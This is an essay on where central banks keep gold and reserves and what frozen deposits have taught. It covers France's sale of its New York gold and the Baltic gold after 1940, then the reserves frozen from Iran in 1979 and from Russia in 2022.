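The Banque de France began storing gold at the New York Fed in the late 1920s, according to The Northern Miner's *France pulls last gold held in US for $15B gain*. France brought home most of its gold held abroad under President Charles de Gaulle, who publicly complained that the Bretton Woods system let the United States pay its foreign debts in its own currency. France withdrew about 3,000 tonnes between 1963 and 1966, according to *French Central Bank Sells New York Gold* (Maharrey, 2026).

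That was more than twenty times as much gold as France sold in 2025–2026, and it largely determined where the country keeps its reserve. By 2025 only about 5% of France's 2,437 tonnes was in New York.

### Why no bar crossed the Atlantic

The bars in New York did not meet the London Good Delivery standard. The Banque de France has been replacing such bars since 2005 and has brought 1,784 tonnes of gold up to standard, according to its results presentation (Banque de France, 2026). An internal audit in 2024 recommended doing the same with the gold in New York.

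The Banque de France could have shipped the old bars to a refinery and then to Paris. In an April 2026 statement, it called this "a lengthy and risky logistical operation" and said that selling the bars and then buying replacements was "the simplest solution" (Banque de France, 2026).

The word "lengthy" is questionable. DNB had shipped almost as much gold, 122.5 tonnes, from New York to Amsterdam in 2014, and the French sales took about seven months, though recasting the bars would have added time to a transfer. At the rate Germany paid per tonne, which included some recasting, moving 129 tonnes would have cost about €1.5 million, or roughly 0.01% of the gold's value, although insurance would have cost more at 2025 prices.

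The stronger reasons for selling the gold rather than shipping it were probably risk and discretion. A sale within the New York vault doesn't require the carriers, guards and insurers that a shipment does, any of whom might talk. The Banque de France announced the operation in March 2026, after it was over, and so avoided the suspicion Germany faced when its first shipment from New York came to only five tonnes.

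As with the later Dutch sale, the price could have risen before the Banque de France bought the gold back. If the bank had sold everything in July 2025 and waited until January to buy, it could have afforded much less gold. It instead split the exchange into 26 operations, averaging about five tonnes and more than €500 million each. Even so, a 1% rise between one sale and the matching purchase would have cost it over €5 million, more than three times the estimated cost of shipping all 129 tonnes. A central bank can avoid this risk by agreeing both prices at once with the same dealer, but then it has to trust the dealer to deliver.

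The method also requires buyers in New York for old bars, sellers in Europe with enough standard ones, and an American government that lets the money leave. Dividing the sales limited how much cash was exposed at any moment, but a freeze halfway through would still have caught all the unsold gold.

### A gain of €12.8 billion, and the same amount of gold

The operation produced a gain of €12.8 billion, €11 billion of it in 2025 and €1.8 billion in 2026. Brussels Signal's *France withdraws entire gold reserve from US* (2026) called it "a very profitable deal", but France's gold holdings remained unchanged at 2,437 tonnes.

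The gain comes from how euro area central banks record gold. They value it at the market price, but they keep any increase over the purchase price in a separate revaluation account and count it as profit only when they sell. Banque de France's *Annual Report 2025* gives the first two rows of the table, and the third is the difference between them.

| French gold reserve | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
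|---|---|---|
| Market value | €196.7 billion | €287.5 billion |
| Increase not yet counted as profit | €177.3 billion | €257.0 billion |
| Purchase cost | €19.4 billion | €30.5 billion |

At the end of 2024, the average purchase cost was about €248 an ounce, or about €99,000 for a 400-ounce bar. At the end of 2025, such a bar was worth almost €1.5 million. If the Banque de France sold one and bought another at that price, it would record a profit of nearly €1.4 million and still own one bar. A later sale would bring much less profit, because the new bar's purchase cost would be almost €1.5 million. Such replacements are why the total purchase cost in the table rose by €11 billion in 2025 while the quantity of gold stayed the same.

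The gain belonged to all French citizens, as the Banque de France said in its April statement, but it had already belonged to them before the sale, as part of the revaluation account. The operation could have made France richer only if the new bars had cost less than the old ones sold for. Changes in the gold price matter far more. France's official reserves fell by €30.9 billion in March 2026, including the effect of price changes, according to Direction générale du Trésor's *Les avoirs de réserve officiels et autres avoirs en devises* (2026).

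The €11 billion gain on gold did move some money from the central bank to the government through corporation tax, though both belong to the French state. The Banque de France had lost €7.7 billion in 2024, mainly because it was paying banks more interest on their deposits than it earned on bonds it had bought when rates were low. For 2025, *Comprendre les comptes annuels et les équilibres financiers 2025* (Banque de France, 2026) reports a profit of €8.1 billion after €1.5 billion in corporation tax. Profit before tax was €9.7 billion, less than the gain on gold, so without that gain, and with everything else unchanged, the bank would have had no profit to tax.

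### The governor's denial

François Villeroy de Galhau, then governor of the Banque de France, said the decision to keep the new bars in Paris was not politically motivated. He explained that bars of the higher standard trade on a European market (Thomas, 2026, *French central bank books $15 billion gain on gold reserve upgrade*).

This explains why France bought the gold in Europe, but not why it chose to store it in Paris. A central bank interested only in trading would have left the bars in London, as DNB did.

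Several commentators therefore doubted the denial. Maharrey, who works for a gold dealer, thinks the move was at least partly political and writes that it slightly reduced American control over French finances. Brussels Signal places it in a wider trend of states seeking tighter control over strategic assets. According to Yicai's *法国国家黄金储备全部归集至本土* (2026), Éric Monnet of the Paris School of Economics mentioned the better bars and the financial gain, but also saw concern for sovereignty and the gold's safety. Yicai took his remarks from Chinese state television, which may have stressed the part most awkward for Washington.

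Villeroy de Galhau was unhappy with American policy, but that does not show that he expected the United States to take French gold. In a radio interview in March 2025, four months before the sales began, he called Donald Trump's policy "very bad" and unpredictable (transcript in Banque de France (2025)). That October, while the sales were under way, he told an audience in New York that he spoke as a European and a friend of America, and that the past year had severely tested this double identity (Villeroy de Galhau (2025), in *Préserver le dialogue transatlantique malgré nos divergences récentes*).

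The dates mostly support him. The replacement programme was twenty years old, and the audit came before Trump returned to office in January 2025. France also kept the dollar's share of its currency reserves at 60%, as EconoTimes' *European gold moves leave dollar reserves dominant, Fed study finds* (2026) reports. One point against him is that the Banque de France replaced its New York gold before finishing the work at home. It still has 134 tonnes of old bars and coins in Paris, which it doesn't expect to bring up to standard until 2028.

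It may also have wanted the profit. After a compulsory transfer to reserves, the rest of the 2025 profit exactly covered the loss carried forward from 2024. This motive could help explain the timing, since gold was expensive and the losses were recent. The motive explains the choice of New York less well, because selling old bars in Paris would have produced the same kind of gain.

The Banque de France would probably have replaced the New York bars whoever was US president. It already kept nearly all its gold in Paris, so it need not have been especially worried about the US government to put the new bars there. Trump's return may have made it easier to decide to leave no gold in New York, but no published evidence shows this.

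### Everything at home

France now holds all its gold in Paris, so no foreign government can freeze it, and no foreign court or minister can decide who may give orders about it. But almost anything that goes wrong in Paris could affect the whole reserve.

The operation changed this balance only slightly. It removed the risk of an American freeze from gold worth about €15 billion at the end of 2025, and raised the share of the reserve held in France from about 95% to 100%. Kitco (2026) and The Northern Miner report that the whole reserve is in La Souterraine, the Banque de France's underground vault in Paris. According to the central bank's own page on its reserves, the gold is "mainly" there (Banque de France), so a small part may be elsewhere in France.

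Gold is slower to sell in Paris than in London, but France's gold in New York was also hard to trade, because the bars were below standard and only official depositors could buy them there. Moving to Paris therefore made the gold little harder to sell, although moving to London would have made it somewhat easier.

Paris may also be a better place to trade gold than most national vaults. In 2019 members of the French parliament asked about a plan by the Banque de France and the American bank JPMorgan to create a gold market there. According to Verchère's *Création d'un marché de l'or parisien*, the market would offer other central banks services previously available to them only in London. *Création d'un marché de l'or* (Bruneel, 2019) describes one of these services, swaps of gold for foreign currency.

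The Banque de France now offers gold custody and investment services to institutions and commercial banks, and accepts only bars that meet the London market's criteria (Banque de France's *Gold supply chain due diligence policies and practices* (2026)). A buyer could therefore take ownership of French bars without moving them, but it might not be willing to leave them in Paris during a crisis that threatened France. The Banque de France could then first sell its foreign securities, which were worth about €30 billion at the end of 2025. But roughly half of its foreign currency assets are in dollars, and the United States could freeze those.

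**Sabotage.** The vault lies 27 metres underground, and gold survives fire and explosions, so an attacker could more easily block access to the gold than destroy it. Flooding, a collapsed shaft or contamination could keep the Banque de France from its bars for weeks or months, much as a freeze would. A second vault elsewhere in France would reduce this risk without involving another government.

**Invasion.** France is unlikely to be invaded, since it has nuclear weapons and allies on its land borders in Europe. The Spectator Australia's *France takes its 129 tonnes of gold out of New York* (2026) nonetheless repeats a joke that France got its gold away from New York's communists only to leave it within Russia's reach. A small state next to Russia would face a greater risk if it made the same choice as France.

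Even so, France has had to evacuate its gold before. La Souterraine has housed the reserve since 1927, according to the Banque de France. A deep vault protects gold from thieves, but an occupying army has time to open it. The Banque de France had moved much of its gold to branches nearer the coast before German troops took Paris in 1940. In May and June of that year, ships carried gold from French ports to North America, Martinique and West Africa. The last shipment from Brest left on 18 June, a day before German troops reached the city. Germany captured practically none of France's own reserve.

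The evacuation worked because France had some warning, a navy and territory overseas, and because the gold was no longer all in Paris. With the whole reserve in one vault again, the Banque de France would have to start earlier or move faster. Deciding when to start would be harder than moving the weight, because a visible evacuation could cause panic. The 2,437 tonnes would fill about 120 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each.

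Belgium fared worse in 1940. Its central bank had entrusted nearly 200 tonnes of gold to the Banque de France, which shipped it to West Africa. After France's defeat, the collaborationist Vichy government handed the gold to the Germans, and France had to replace it from its own reserve after the liberation. Shipping the gold to Africa had kept it from the German army, but the Banque de France still answered to a government under German pressure.

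French gold in New York escaped that pressure because the United States froze French assets in June 1940, before the armistice, so neither Vichy nor Germany could draw on it. France gave up this kind of protection when it sold its last bars there. It could regain some of that protection by keeping some gold in its overseas territories, as it did in Martinique during the war, but those bars would be even slower to sell, and their custodian would still answer to whoever governed in Paris.

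## The Baltic states after 1940: the same claim before different custodians

Soviet troops occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940, and the Soviet Union annexed them that summer. It turned the Bank of Lithuania into an office of the Soviet State Bank and asked foreign custodians for the Lithuanian gold, according to *Third lecture 3X3* (2016), from the Lithuanian central bank's Money Museum. The Soviet Union also claimed the Estonian and Latvian gold. Because the same claimant approached several custodians at about the same time, differences in what happened to the gold come mostly from the custodians and their governments.

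### Where the gold was

Lithuania's gold is the best documented. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Is the Lithuanian Gold Safe in London?* puts the amount abroad at 9,593 kg, in five countries. The Bank of England held 2,947 kg, the Banque de France 2,247 kg and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Switzerland, 632 kg. The remaining 3,770 kg or so was in Sweden and the United States. In 1992 Sweden paid Lithuania 21.1 million German marks for the gold it had held, enough to buy roughly 1.2 tonnes at the time. If that was full compensation, the United States had held about 2.5 tonnes.

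Latvia eventually recovered 7.7 tonnes of gold from the Bank of England, the Banque de France, the BIS and the US Federal Reserve, according to Latvijas Banka's *Recovery of Latvia's Gold* (2017). Britain returned 6.6 tonnes of this. The Los Angeles Times' *Baltic Gold Could Be Headed Home* reported that France had one tonne, so the BIS and the Federal Reserve can't have held much.

Estonia's total is less certain. In *The Price of Continuity*, a thesis on how Estonia's consulate in New York covered its expenses, Kangro (2023) reports that about a quarter of the gold was in Sweden and most of the rest in Britain. By autumn 1939 this worried the Estonian government, because Britain was at war and Sweden was strictly neutral, so neither seemed likely to lend Estonia money quickly for its defence. In December the president of the Bank of Estonia began arranging to move 72,000 ounces (2.2 tonnes)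 from London to New York. He wanted a custodian whose country could lend, but six months later Estonia needed one that would refuse a demand from Moscow.

### Who sent gold to Moscow

Sweden's central bank sent the gold it held for Lithuania to Moscow, and probably the gold it held for Estonia too. The United States, Britain and Switzerland refused to hand over Baltic gold in July 1940 because they did not recognise the Soviet occupation, according to *TSRS bandymai perimti Lietuvos banko auksą ir sąskaitas užsienyje 1940–1941 metais* (2005), a study based mainly on Lithuanian state archives.

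Bank accounts were less safe than gold. Italy, Romania and Hungary transferred Lithuanian accounts to the Soviet State Bank. Germany agreed to do the same because of its 1939 pact with the Soviet Union, but German banks kept delaying. French banks were willing but wanted compensation. Many negotiations were still going on when Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, so most of the accounts never went to Moscow.

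The United States did the most to support the old owners. It froze Baltic assets and continued to treat the three countries' diplomats as representatives of independent states, though at first this brought the diplomats no money. Johannes Kaiv, Estonia's acting consul general in New York, had $4,525 in his safe, enough for about two months. When he asked the Treasury how much Estonian property it had frozen, it replied that the information was not available.

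In April 1941 Congress let the Secretary of State authorise such diplomats to manage their countries' property. The United States later used the same procedure for the Afghan central bank's money. By May 1941, Kaiv was paying the consulate's bills from Estonia's dollar accounts, but neither he nor his successor got access to the gold. Lithuania's gold in the United States, however, was used to pay its diplomats in exile.

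This arrangement kept Moscow away from the money but left few people to watch over it. Kangro concludes that bad decisions by Kaiv and his successor, Ernst Jaakson, lost Estonia's funds in the United States. The State Department could check their budgets, but no government in Tallinn could replace either man.

### How Britain spent gold it would not give up

Britain froze the gold to protect its citizens' interests. A minister explained in Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament, that the Soviet authorities had seized British property in the Baltic states and would not take over those states' foreign debts, which included three loans raised in London. The Evening Post's *The Baltic Gold* (1940) reported that in August 1940 another minister, R. A. Butler, saw no reason why the two governments should not reach a settlement.

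Britain and the Soviet Union took more than 27 years to reach a settlement. Denza and Poulsen (2023), in *Settling Russia's Imperial and Baltic Debts*, reconstruct the negotiations from British government files. Moscow claimed that its State Bank had bought the gold from the three Baltic central banks shortly before the annexation, but no document supported this. When Britain refused to release the gold, the Soviet Union stopped paying what it owed British investors in two Siberian mining ventures, Lena Goldfields and Tetiuhe.

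From 1946 Britain accepted that the Soviet Union controlled the annexed Baltic states (de facto recognition), but never that its rule was lawful (de jure recognition). The Foreign Office held that a de facto ruler could make laws inside the territory but did not inherit the state's property abroad. Its legal adviser thought this sensible, because if Britain handed the property over and later withdrew de facto recognition, it would be unable to return the property to its old owner. On this reasoning, the gold still belonged to the Baltic states.

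Government lawyers then argued that Britain could seize Baltic assets as a form of self-help, because British citizens had lost property in the Baltic states and had no court to turn to. Once Britain had seized the assets, international law did not restrict how it used them. One Foreign Office paper argued that Britain could have spent them on colonial development in Guiana.

The British government drafted a bill in 1949 but shelved it after its embassy in Moscow warned that the Soviet Union might retaliate. The Soviets could default on an agreement under which Britain had supplied about £40 million of equipment. Officials decided to wait until after 1960, when Britain would have less to lose. For more than a decade, fear of Soviet retaliation protected the Baltic gold in London better than the owners' legal title did.

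Serious talks began in 1965 and took 37 meetings. The British side wanted a note saying the agreement did not change Britain's position on recognition. The Soviet side said it would replace the page with a clean one if the British signatory added such words, and the British dropped the idea.

The two governments agreed on 5 January 1968 not to pursue their claims against each other. Britain could now use the gold to compensate its own citizens without having said that the gold belonged to Moscow. Claimants received about 43% of the £15 million they had lost. A fifth of the gold went to investors in the two Siberian mines, whose losses were unrelated to the Baltic states. Britain also paid the Soviet Union £500,000, to be spent on British shoes, clothes and other goods.

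Britain had already sold the gold for £5.8 million on 29 June 1967 so that it could invest the proceeds and earn interest, according to Hansard (1967). It devalued the pound that November. By mid-December the gold would have fetched £6.7 million, while the investments were worth £5.9 million, according to another answer in Hansard (1967).

Jo Grimond, a Liberal member of parliament, called the deal "one of the most squalid minor embezzlements ever perpetrated by a British Government". The Conservatives attacked it too, although a committee of Churchill's cabinet had approved a similar plan in 1954. In the early 1990s the Treasury's chief lawyer still defended the deal, arguing that Britain had acted in good faith to meet legitimate claims when nobody could foresee Baltic independence. This defence is fair for the London loans, because the Baltic states had owed that money themselves. It is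 much weaker for the property the Soviet authorities had seized, and it fails for the Siberian mines.

### What the owners got back

Britain recognised the independence of the three states on 27 August 1991. In January 1992 it offered each state as much gold as its central bank had deposited before 1940, or the equivalent in money (Hansard 1992). Denza and Poulsen report that the Foreign Office accepted that Britain owed compensation under international law. Officials also thought that insisting on arbitration would look mean, and that Britain might lose.

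The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes* (1992) with Estonia provided for the transfer of 154,755 ounces of gold on 31 March 1992. A parallel *Exchange of Notes* (1992) provided for the transfer of 94,748 ounces to Lithuania on the same day, and Latvia's *Exchange of Notes* (1993) provided for 210,720 ounces a year later. Britain repaid ounces rather than the pounds it had received in 1967. This made a large difference, because the gold it had sold for £5.8 million was worth about £112 million by 1990.

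In return, the three states agreed to protect Britain against anyone else who claimed the gold, and their governments dropped other claims, including those for ships that Britain had detained. According to Hansard (1969), Moscow had valued the Baltic ships that Britain requisitioned during the war at £2.1 million. That was more than a third of what the gold fetched.

Recovering the gold from France was simpler because France still had it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the French foreign minister, Roland Dumas, promised in August 1991 that Lithuania would get all of it back. France returned it in 1992. The BIS kept 62 kg to cover a loss on its own frozen account in Lithuania and gave up the other 570 kg.

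| Custodian | Baltic gold in 1940 | Answer to Moscow | What the owners received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 14.3 t (Latvia 6.6, Estonia 4.8, Lithuania 2.9) | refused | the same weight in 1992–1993; Britain had sold the original gold in 1967 |
| Banque de France | about 3.2 t (Lithuania 2.2, Latvia 1.0) | kept the gold | Lithuania's gold in 1992, Latvia's between 1991 and 1994 |
| US Federal Reserve | Lithuania perhaps 2.5 t, Latvia a little, Estonia uncertain | refused | Latvia's gold; Lithuania's had paid for its diplomats |
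| Sweden's central bank | Lithuania perhaps 1.2 t, and about a quarter of Estonia's gold | handed over Lithuania's gold, probably Estonia's too | 21.1 million marks for Lithuania in 1992 |
| BIS | Lithuania 0.6 t, Latvia a little | kept the gold | 0.57 t for Lithuania in 1992; Latvia's gold between 1991 and 1994 |

### Why the custodians differed

Sweden and Switzerland were both neutral but gave opposite answers, so neutrality explains little. Sweden was more exposed to pressure, because the Soviet Union had just taken the opposite shore of the Baltic Sea and German troops were in Denmark and Norway. Swedish private banks nevertheless refused to transfer any Lithuanian accounts, so the central bank was probably following Swedish foreign policy rather than a rule that bound every bank in the country.

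France was in a weaker position than Sweden, and the Vichy government gave Belgium's gold to the Germans. But the Baltic gold in French hands may have survived mainly because the Soviet Union, which wanted it, had much less power over Vichy than Germany did. From June 1941, Germany also had no reason to help Moscow get it.

Non-recognition kept the gold in London and New York from Moscow, but it did not stop Britain from using the gold it held. British citizens and firms had more than a thousand outstanding claims on the Soviet Union, but these only partly explain Britain's decision. The United States also had unsettled claims, dating from the Russian Revolution, and did not take Baltic gold to pay them. Britain had weakened its own position by recognising the annexation de facto, which the United States never did. Harold Wilson's Labour government, elected in 1964, also wanted better relations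 with Moscow.

The custodians reached different answers, but they did not decide entirely independently, because governments influenced one another. In the 1950s the Foreign Office warned that even rumours of de jure recognition would cause serious trouble with the Americans, so American policy probably helped to keep Britain from accepting the Soviet claim. A Danish agreement with Moscow in 1964 had the opposite effect, because it suggested that a government could settle its claims without recognising the annexation.

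### Half a century without access

Spreading the gold limited Lithuania's loss. Lithuania recovered about 5.8 of its 9.6 tonnes, or 60%, although only 29% came from custodians that had left the gold untouched. If it had kept everything in Stockholm, it would have received only money, 52 years later. Keeping everything in Paris would have worked out better than spreading it, and so eventually would keeping everything in London, but nobody could have known that in 1939. Any of these cities was safer than Kaunas, where the occupiers took over the central bank.

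The three states kept ownership of their gold, but apart from the Lithuanian gold that paid for diplomats, they could not use any of it during the occupation, when they most needed outside help. They got it back because the Soviet Union collapsed, which no custodian had planned for. Britain considered the matter settled in 1968, and if the Soviet Union had lasted, the Baltic states' title to gold in London would have been worth nothing in practice. By comparison, Venezuela had been unable to use its London gold for about eight years by late 2026.

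The amounts were also small. The Baltic gold in London weighed less than half as much as Venezuela's, and Britain could replace it without much difficulty. A government asked to buy back several hundred tonnes might well have preferred arbitration. But the small amount did not protect the gold either, because the British government made the deal in the 1960s even though officials feared that allies would accuse them of trading away a principle for a few million pounds.

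Lithuania does not seem to have held this against the Bank of England. In January 1992 its president, Vytautas Landsbergis, agreed to leave the replacement gold there, according to the John Major Archive's *Mr Major's Joint Doorstep Interview with Lithuanian President* (1992). Lithuania later stored all its recovered gold in London, including the gold from France and the BIS.

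## Iran in 1979 and Russia in 2022: reserves frozen by one government and by several

Lithuania recovered more than half of its gold partly because its custodians responded differently to Moscow in 1940. In 1979 the United States alone froze Iran's reserves. Russia had moved its reserves around before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and was fairly well protected against a freeze by the United States alone, but the Western governments that could block its reserves did so together.

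### The American freeze of November 1979

On 4 November 1979 Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran and took Americans there hostage. Ten days later the acting foreign minister, Abol-Hassan Banisadr, told a press conference that Iran would withdraw its reserves from American banks. President Jimmy Carter froze them the same day, according to *Why did Chase move so fast?*, which Field and Adam wrote for the magazine Euromoney that December.

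The White House's *Blocking Iranian Government Property Announcement on the President's Action* (1979) gives the purpose of the freeze as ensuring that Iran met its debts to Americans. The treasury secretary, William Miller, said the government had acted "purely in response" to Iran's planned withdrawal, not because of the hostages. The table shows what the Treasury thought it had frozen.

| Where Iran's assets were | Estimate, 19 November 1979 |
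|---|---|
| Foreign branches and subsidiaries of American banks | over $4 billion |
| New York Fed, mostly US government securities | $1.2 billion |
| Banks in the United States | over $1 billion |
| New York Fed, gold | $0.6 billion |
| Other American companies | over $0.5 billion |
| US Treasury, for use by the Defense Department | $0.4 billion |

More than half of the money Carter froze was outside the United States. His order covered it because American banks held it, so keeping dollars in London did not protect them if they were at Citibank's branch there. By the end of November, Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, had sued the London branches of five American banks in the English courts for about $3 billion. Citibank asked the High Court to rule that it did not have to pay. Lawyers expected the litigation to last months or years, and Iran eventually recovered the deposits through a political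 settlement.

The freeze also made Iran look like a bad debtor. On 5 November, Bank Markazi had told the American bank Chase to pay just over $4 million of interest on a $500 million loan from 11 banks. The payment was due ten days later, but the freeze stopped it. Chase then declared a default and asked the lenders whether to demand the whole loan back at once. Seven of the 11 were American, and the majority agreed. Several American banks also used Iran's deposits to cover what Iran owed them.

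Bankers in Europe, Japan and Canada resented this, and their governments had not joined the freeze. Other groups of lenders accepted Iran's payments through non-American banks. A non-American custodian would therefore have helped Iran in late 1979.

### How the Algiers Accords released the assets

A settlement had to overcome the problem that neither side wanted to go first. Iran wanted its money before it freed the hostages, and the United States wanted the hostages before it gave up the money. Algeria mediated, and both governments agreed to put the assets in escrow, an account from which the holder pays only when agreed conditions are met. The Bank of England would hold the account in the name of Algeria's central bank. The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), known as the Algiers Accords, sets out the order of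 steps:

1. The United States transfers Iran's assets at the New York Fed and in American banks' foreign branches to the escrow account.
2. Algeria's central bank confirms that the Bank of England has received $7.955 billion, including 1,632,917.779 ounces of gold (about 51 tonnes).
3. Iran lets the 52 remaining hostages leave, and Algeria certifies that they have left safely.
4. Algeria's central bank tells the Bank of England to pay out the money.

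If the deal had collapsed before the hostages left, the assets would have gone back to the United States.

The agreement is dated 19 January 1981, and the transfers took place the next day. *Direction involving transfers by the Federal Reserve*, in the American Code of Federal Regulations, required the New York Fed to move the gold first to its own account at the Bank of England and then to Algeria's. Since 51 tonnes can hardly have crossed the Atlantic overnight, the New York Fed probably used bars that were already in London.

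Iran could freely use $2.87 billion, or 36%, of the $7.955 billion. The Bank of England sent $3.667 billion back to the New York Fed to repay loans from groups that included American banks, and kept $1.418 billion for debts still in dispute. Iran's share presumably included the gold, because the other two sums were for paying dollar debts. The parties valued the gold at $940 million, over 50% more than the Treasury's 1979 estimate, so the price had risen while Iran could not sell.

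Deposits in banks inside the United States took longer to transfer. The White House's *Direction to Transfer Iranian Government Assets Held by Domestic Banks* required the banks to hand over the deposits with interest, and cancelled the rights to them that creditors had won in court. Half of the money went to Iran. The other half went into a fund to pay American claims until the fund reached $1 billion, and Iran had to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. A new tribunal in The Hague would decide the claims.

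The last large dispute was about money left over from repaying the loans. The New York Fed still held $485 million of it in March 1986, including interest. The United States argued that only negotiations could settle who got it. The Iran-US Claims Tribunal found in its *Interlocutory Award* (1986) that the United States had promised to restore Iran's financial position and could not keep money that was not needed for the agreed purposes. In 1987, more than seven years after the freeze, Washington agreed to return about $454 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Return $454 Million in Iran Funds*.

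### Russia's precautions before 2022

Russia prepared for the kind of freeze that Iran had suffered. According to Setser's *How to Use Russia's Frozen Assets* (Council on Foreign Relations), no country had done more to move away from the dollar. In the summer of 2019, Russia moved almost all its dollars out of the hands of American custodians. During 2021 it cut the dollar's share of its reserves from 21.2% to 10.9%, while the euro's share rose to 33.9% and the Chinese yuan's to 17.1%, according to Bloomberg (2022). Another 21.5% was gold, all of it kept in Russia.

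The reserves also looked well spread by country. Bank of Russia (2022) gives these shares for June 2021: China 13.8%, France 12.2%, Japan 10.0%, Germany 9.5%, the United States 6.6% and Britain 4.5%. After the invasion, Protothema's *Who Holds Russia's Central Bank Reserves?* (2022) presented these figures as showing which countries held the reserves.

But the report sorted the assets by who had issued them or owed the money, not by who had custody. A French government bond counted as French even if a depository in Belgium held it for Russia. The list does not name Belgium, although one custodian there, Euroclear, held most of the assets that Russia later lost the use of. Euroclear holds securities for investors and collects the payments on them, so Russia's claims on many different debtors could sit with this one depository.

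### About $300 billion frozen

Within days of the invasion, the EU banned all transactions with Russia's central bank. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and Switzerland took similar measures. Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said the country had lost access to $300 billion of its $640 billion in reserves, according to Interfax's *CBR has taken no gold out of Russia*.

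Setser's estimates from late 2025 show how the frozen assets were shared among jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Frozen assets |
|---|---|
| Belgium (Euroclear) | over €193 billion |
| Japan | €25–30 billion |
| Britain | £25 billion, perhaps not all from the central bank |
| France | about €20 billion |
| Luxembourg | perhaps over €10 billion |
| Switzerland | 7.45 billion Swiss francs |
| United States | about $5 billion |

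Setser puts the identified total at about €260 billion, or $301 billion. *Confiscation of immobilised Russian sovereign assets*, a briefing for the European Parliament by Caprile, Peters and Melo Almeida (2025), cites estimates of nearly €300 billion worldwide, about €210 billion of it in the EU. The often-quoted "300 billion" can therefore refer to either dollars or euros. Nobody has published a full account. Luxembourg's government says it has frozen less than €10,000 of the Russian central bank's assets, The Geopost reports, while outside estimates run to €20 billion.

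Even the money at Euroclear depends on several governments. Most of Russia's bonds there have matured, and Euroclear needs banks in the country that issues each currency to pay out the cash. According to the law firm Steptoe, the money was 65% euros, 17% sterling, 8% Canadian dollars and 7% US dollars in late 2024. If Belgium released the sterling, Britain could still block it. Holding several currencies at one custodian gave more governments a veto over parts of Russia's money without giving Russia another way to reach any of it.

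### Why spreading the reserves failed

Spreading assets among custodians protects a depositor only if the custodians' governments decide separately. Suppose each of five governments has a 10% chance of freezing the assets held in its country during some crisis. If they decide independently, the chance that all five freeze them is one in 100,000. If they always act together, it is one in ten, the same as with a single custodian.

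In 2022 the governments all opposed the invasion, which gave them a common reason to act. They also had a reason to act at the same time, because if only one had frozen the reserves, other depositors might have moved their money to its allies, and Russia could have moved whatever was still free. Setser notes that a joint freeze was bound to have only a modest effect on any one member's currency. The allies that offer the most attractive places to keep reserves therefore have an incentive to refuse access jointly.

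Russia's precautions would have worked much better against the United States alone. Washington directly froze only about $5 billion, and Euroclear held about $15 billion more in dollars, which together made up about 3% of Russia's reserves. Even if the United States had frozen all of Russia's dollar reserves, it would have blocked 11% of the total, though it could also have pressured foreign banks.

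China did not join the freeze, so it did not affect the 17% of Russia's reserves held in yuan. Russia could have protected more of its reserves by holding more yuan, but it would then have depended heavily on China, and yuan are less useful than euros for buying goods elsewhere.

Russia also had some protection within the EU, at least on paper, because member states had to renew the sanctions unanimously every six months. A single friendly government could therefore have ended the freeze, and Hungary threatened to use its veto. On 12 December 2025 the EU froze the assets indefinitely, which removed the need for renewal, according to Beyond the Horizon's *The European Union Agreed to Indefinitely Freeze Russian Assets*. A depositor that relies on one friendly custodian in a group also has to consider whether the others can change the voting rules.

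### The legal position in late 2026

In its lawsuit against the indefinite freeze, the Russian central bank argues that the EU adopted the measure by majority vote when it needed a unanimous one. The bank also complains that the measure stops it from enforcing any court judgment about the assets. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported that in October 2026 the court let 12 member states join the case on the EU's side, over the bank's objections.

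The central bank has had more success at home, where a Moscow court awarded it nearly €200 billion in damages from Euroclear in May. The EU responded in July with a regulation against recognising such rulings, and the central bank challenged that too in September, according to *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The award could matter if Euroclear has assets in a country willing to enforce it.

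The EU has redirected to Ukraine most of the interest earned on Russia's frozen cash at Euroclear. The cash came from matured bonds, and the interest on it belonged to Euroclear because its contract with Russia's central bank gives the bank no interest after a bond matures. In October 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid out of such income. Euroclear had handed over about €6.6 billion by May 2026, according to The Insider's *Euroclear transfers €6.6 billion to Ukraine from proceeds of frozen Russian assets* (2026). Hungary challenged this use of the money and lost in September, as Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026) reports. Frozen gold bars would have produced no such income, because gold pays no interest.

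The EU has not managed to use the principal. Under a 2025 plan, Euroclear would have lent the cash to the EU at no interest, and the EU would have lent it to Ukraine. Ukraine would have repaid the loan only out of Russian compensation for war damage. Belgium feared it would have to pay if Russia won in court. Its prime minister, Bart De Wever, remarked that Belgium held the largest share of the frozen assets, but that other countries held some too.

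That attempt failed, and governments took up the question again in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions on Russian assets* (2026). But on 18 November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine, Katarína Mathernová, said bringing the assets into talks on the EU's 2028–2034 budget "would make the discussion impossible". The European Commission instead proposed another €45 billion loan to Ukraine that day, Shandra reports in *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table* (2026).

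The size of Russia's deposit seems to have helped protect the principal. Euroclear had €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to RT's *Euroclear хранил на своём балансе €204 млрд российских активов на конец сентября* (2026). Its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said that Russian money made up more than 80% of the balance sheet and that no amount of capital would let Euroclear survive a unilateral confiscation. Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026) reported that shareholders, including the Belgian state, would have to help first. Belgium could not spend €200 billion and replace it later, which is what Britain did with the much smaller Baltic deposits.

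### Gold at home, but fewer buyers

Russia's gold escaped the freeze because it was in Russian vaults. It was worth $133 billion at the end of 2021, according to *Russia's foreign currency and gold reserves hit record high* (2022) by BOFIT, a research institute at Finland's central bank. By the end of September 2026 it was worth $301.6 billion, according to Kitco News' *Russia sells 6.2 tonnes of gold in September* (2026). That roughly equals Setser's estimate of everything frozen abroad.

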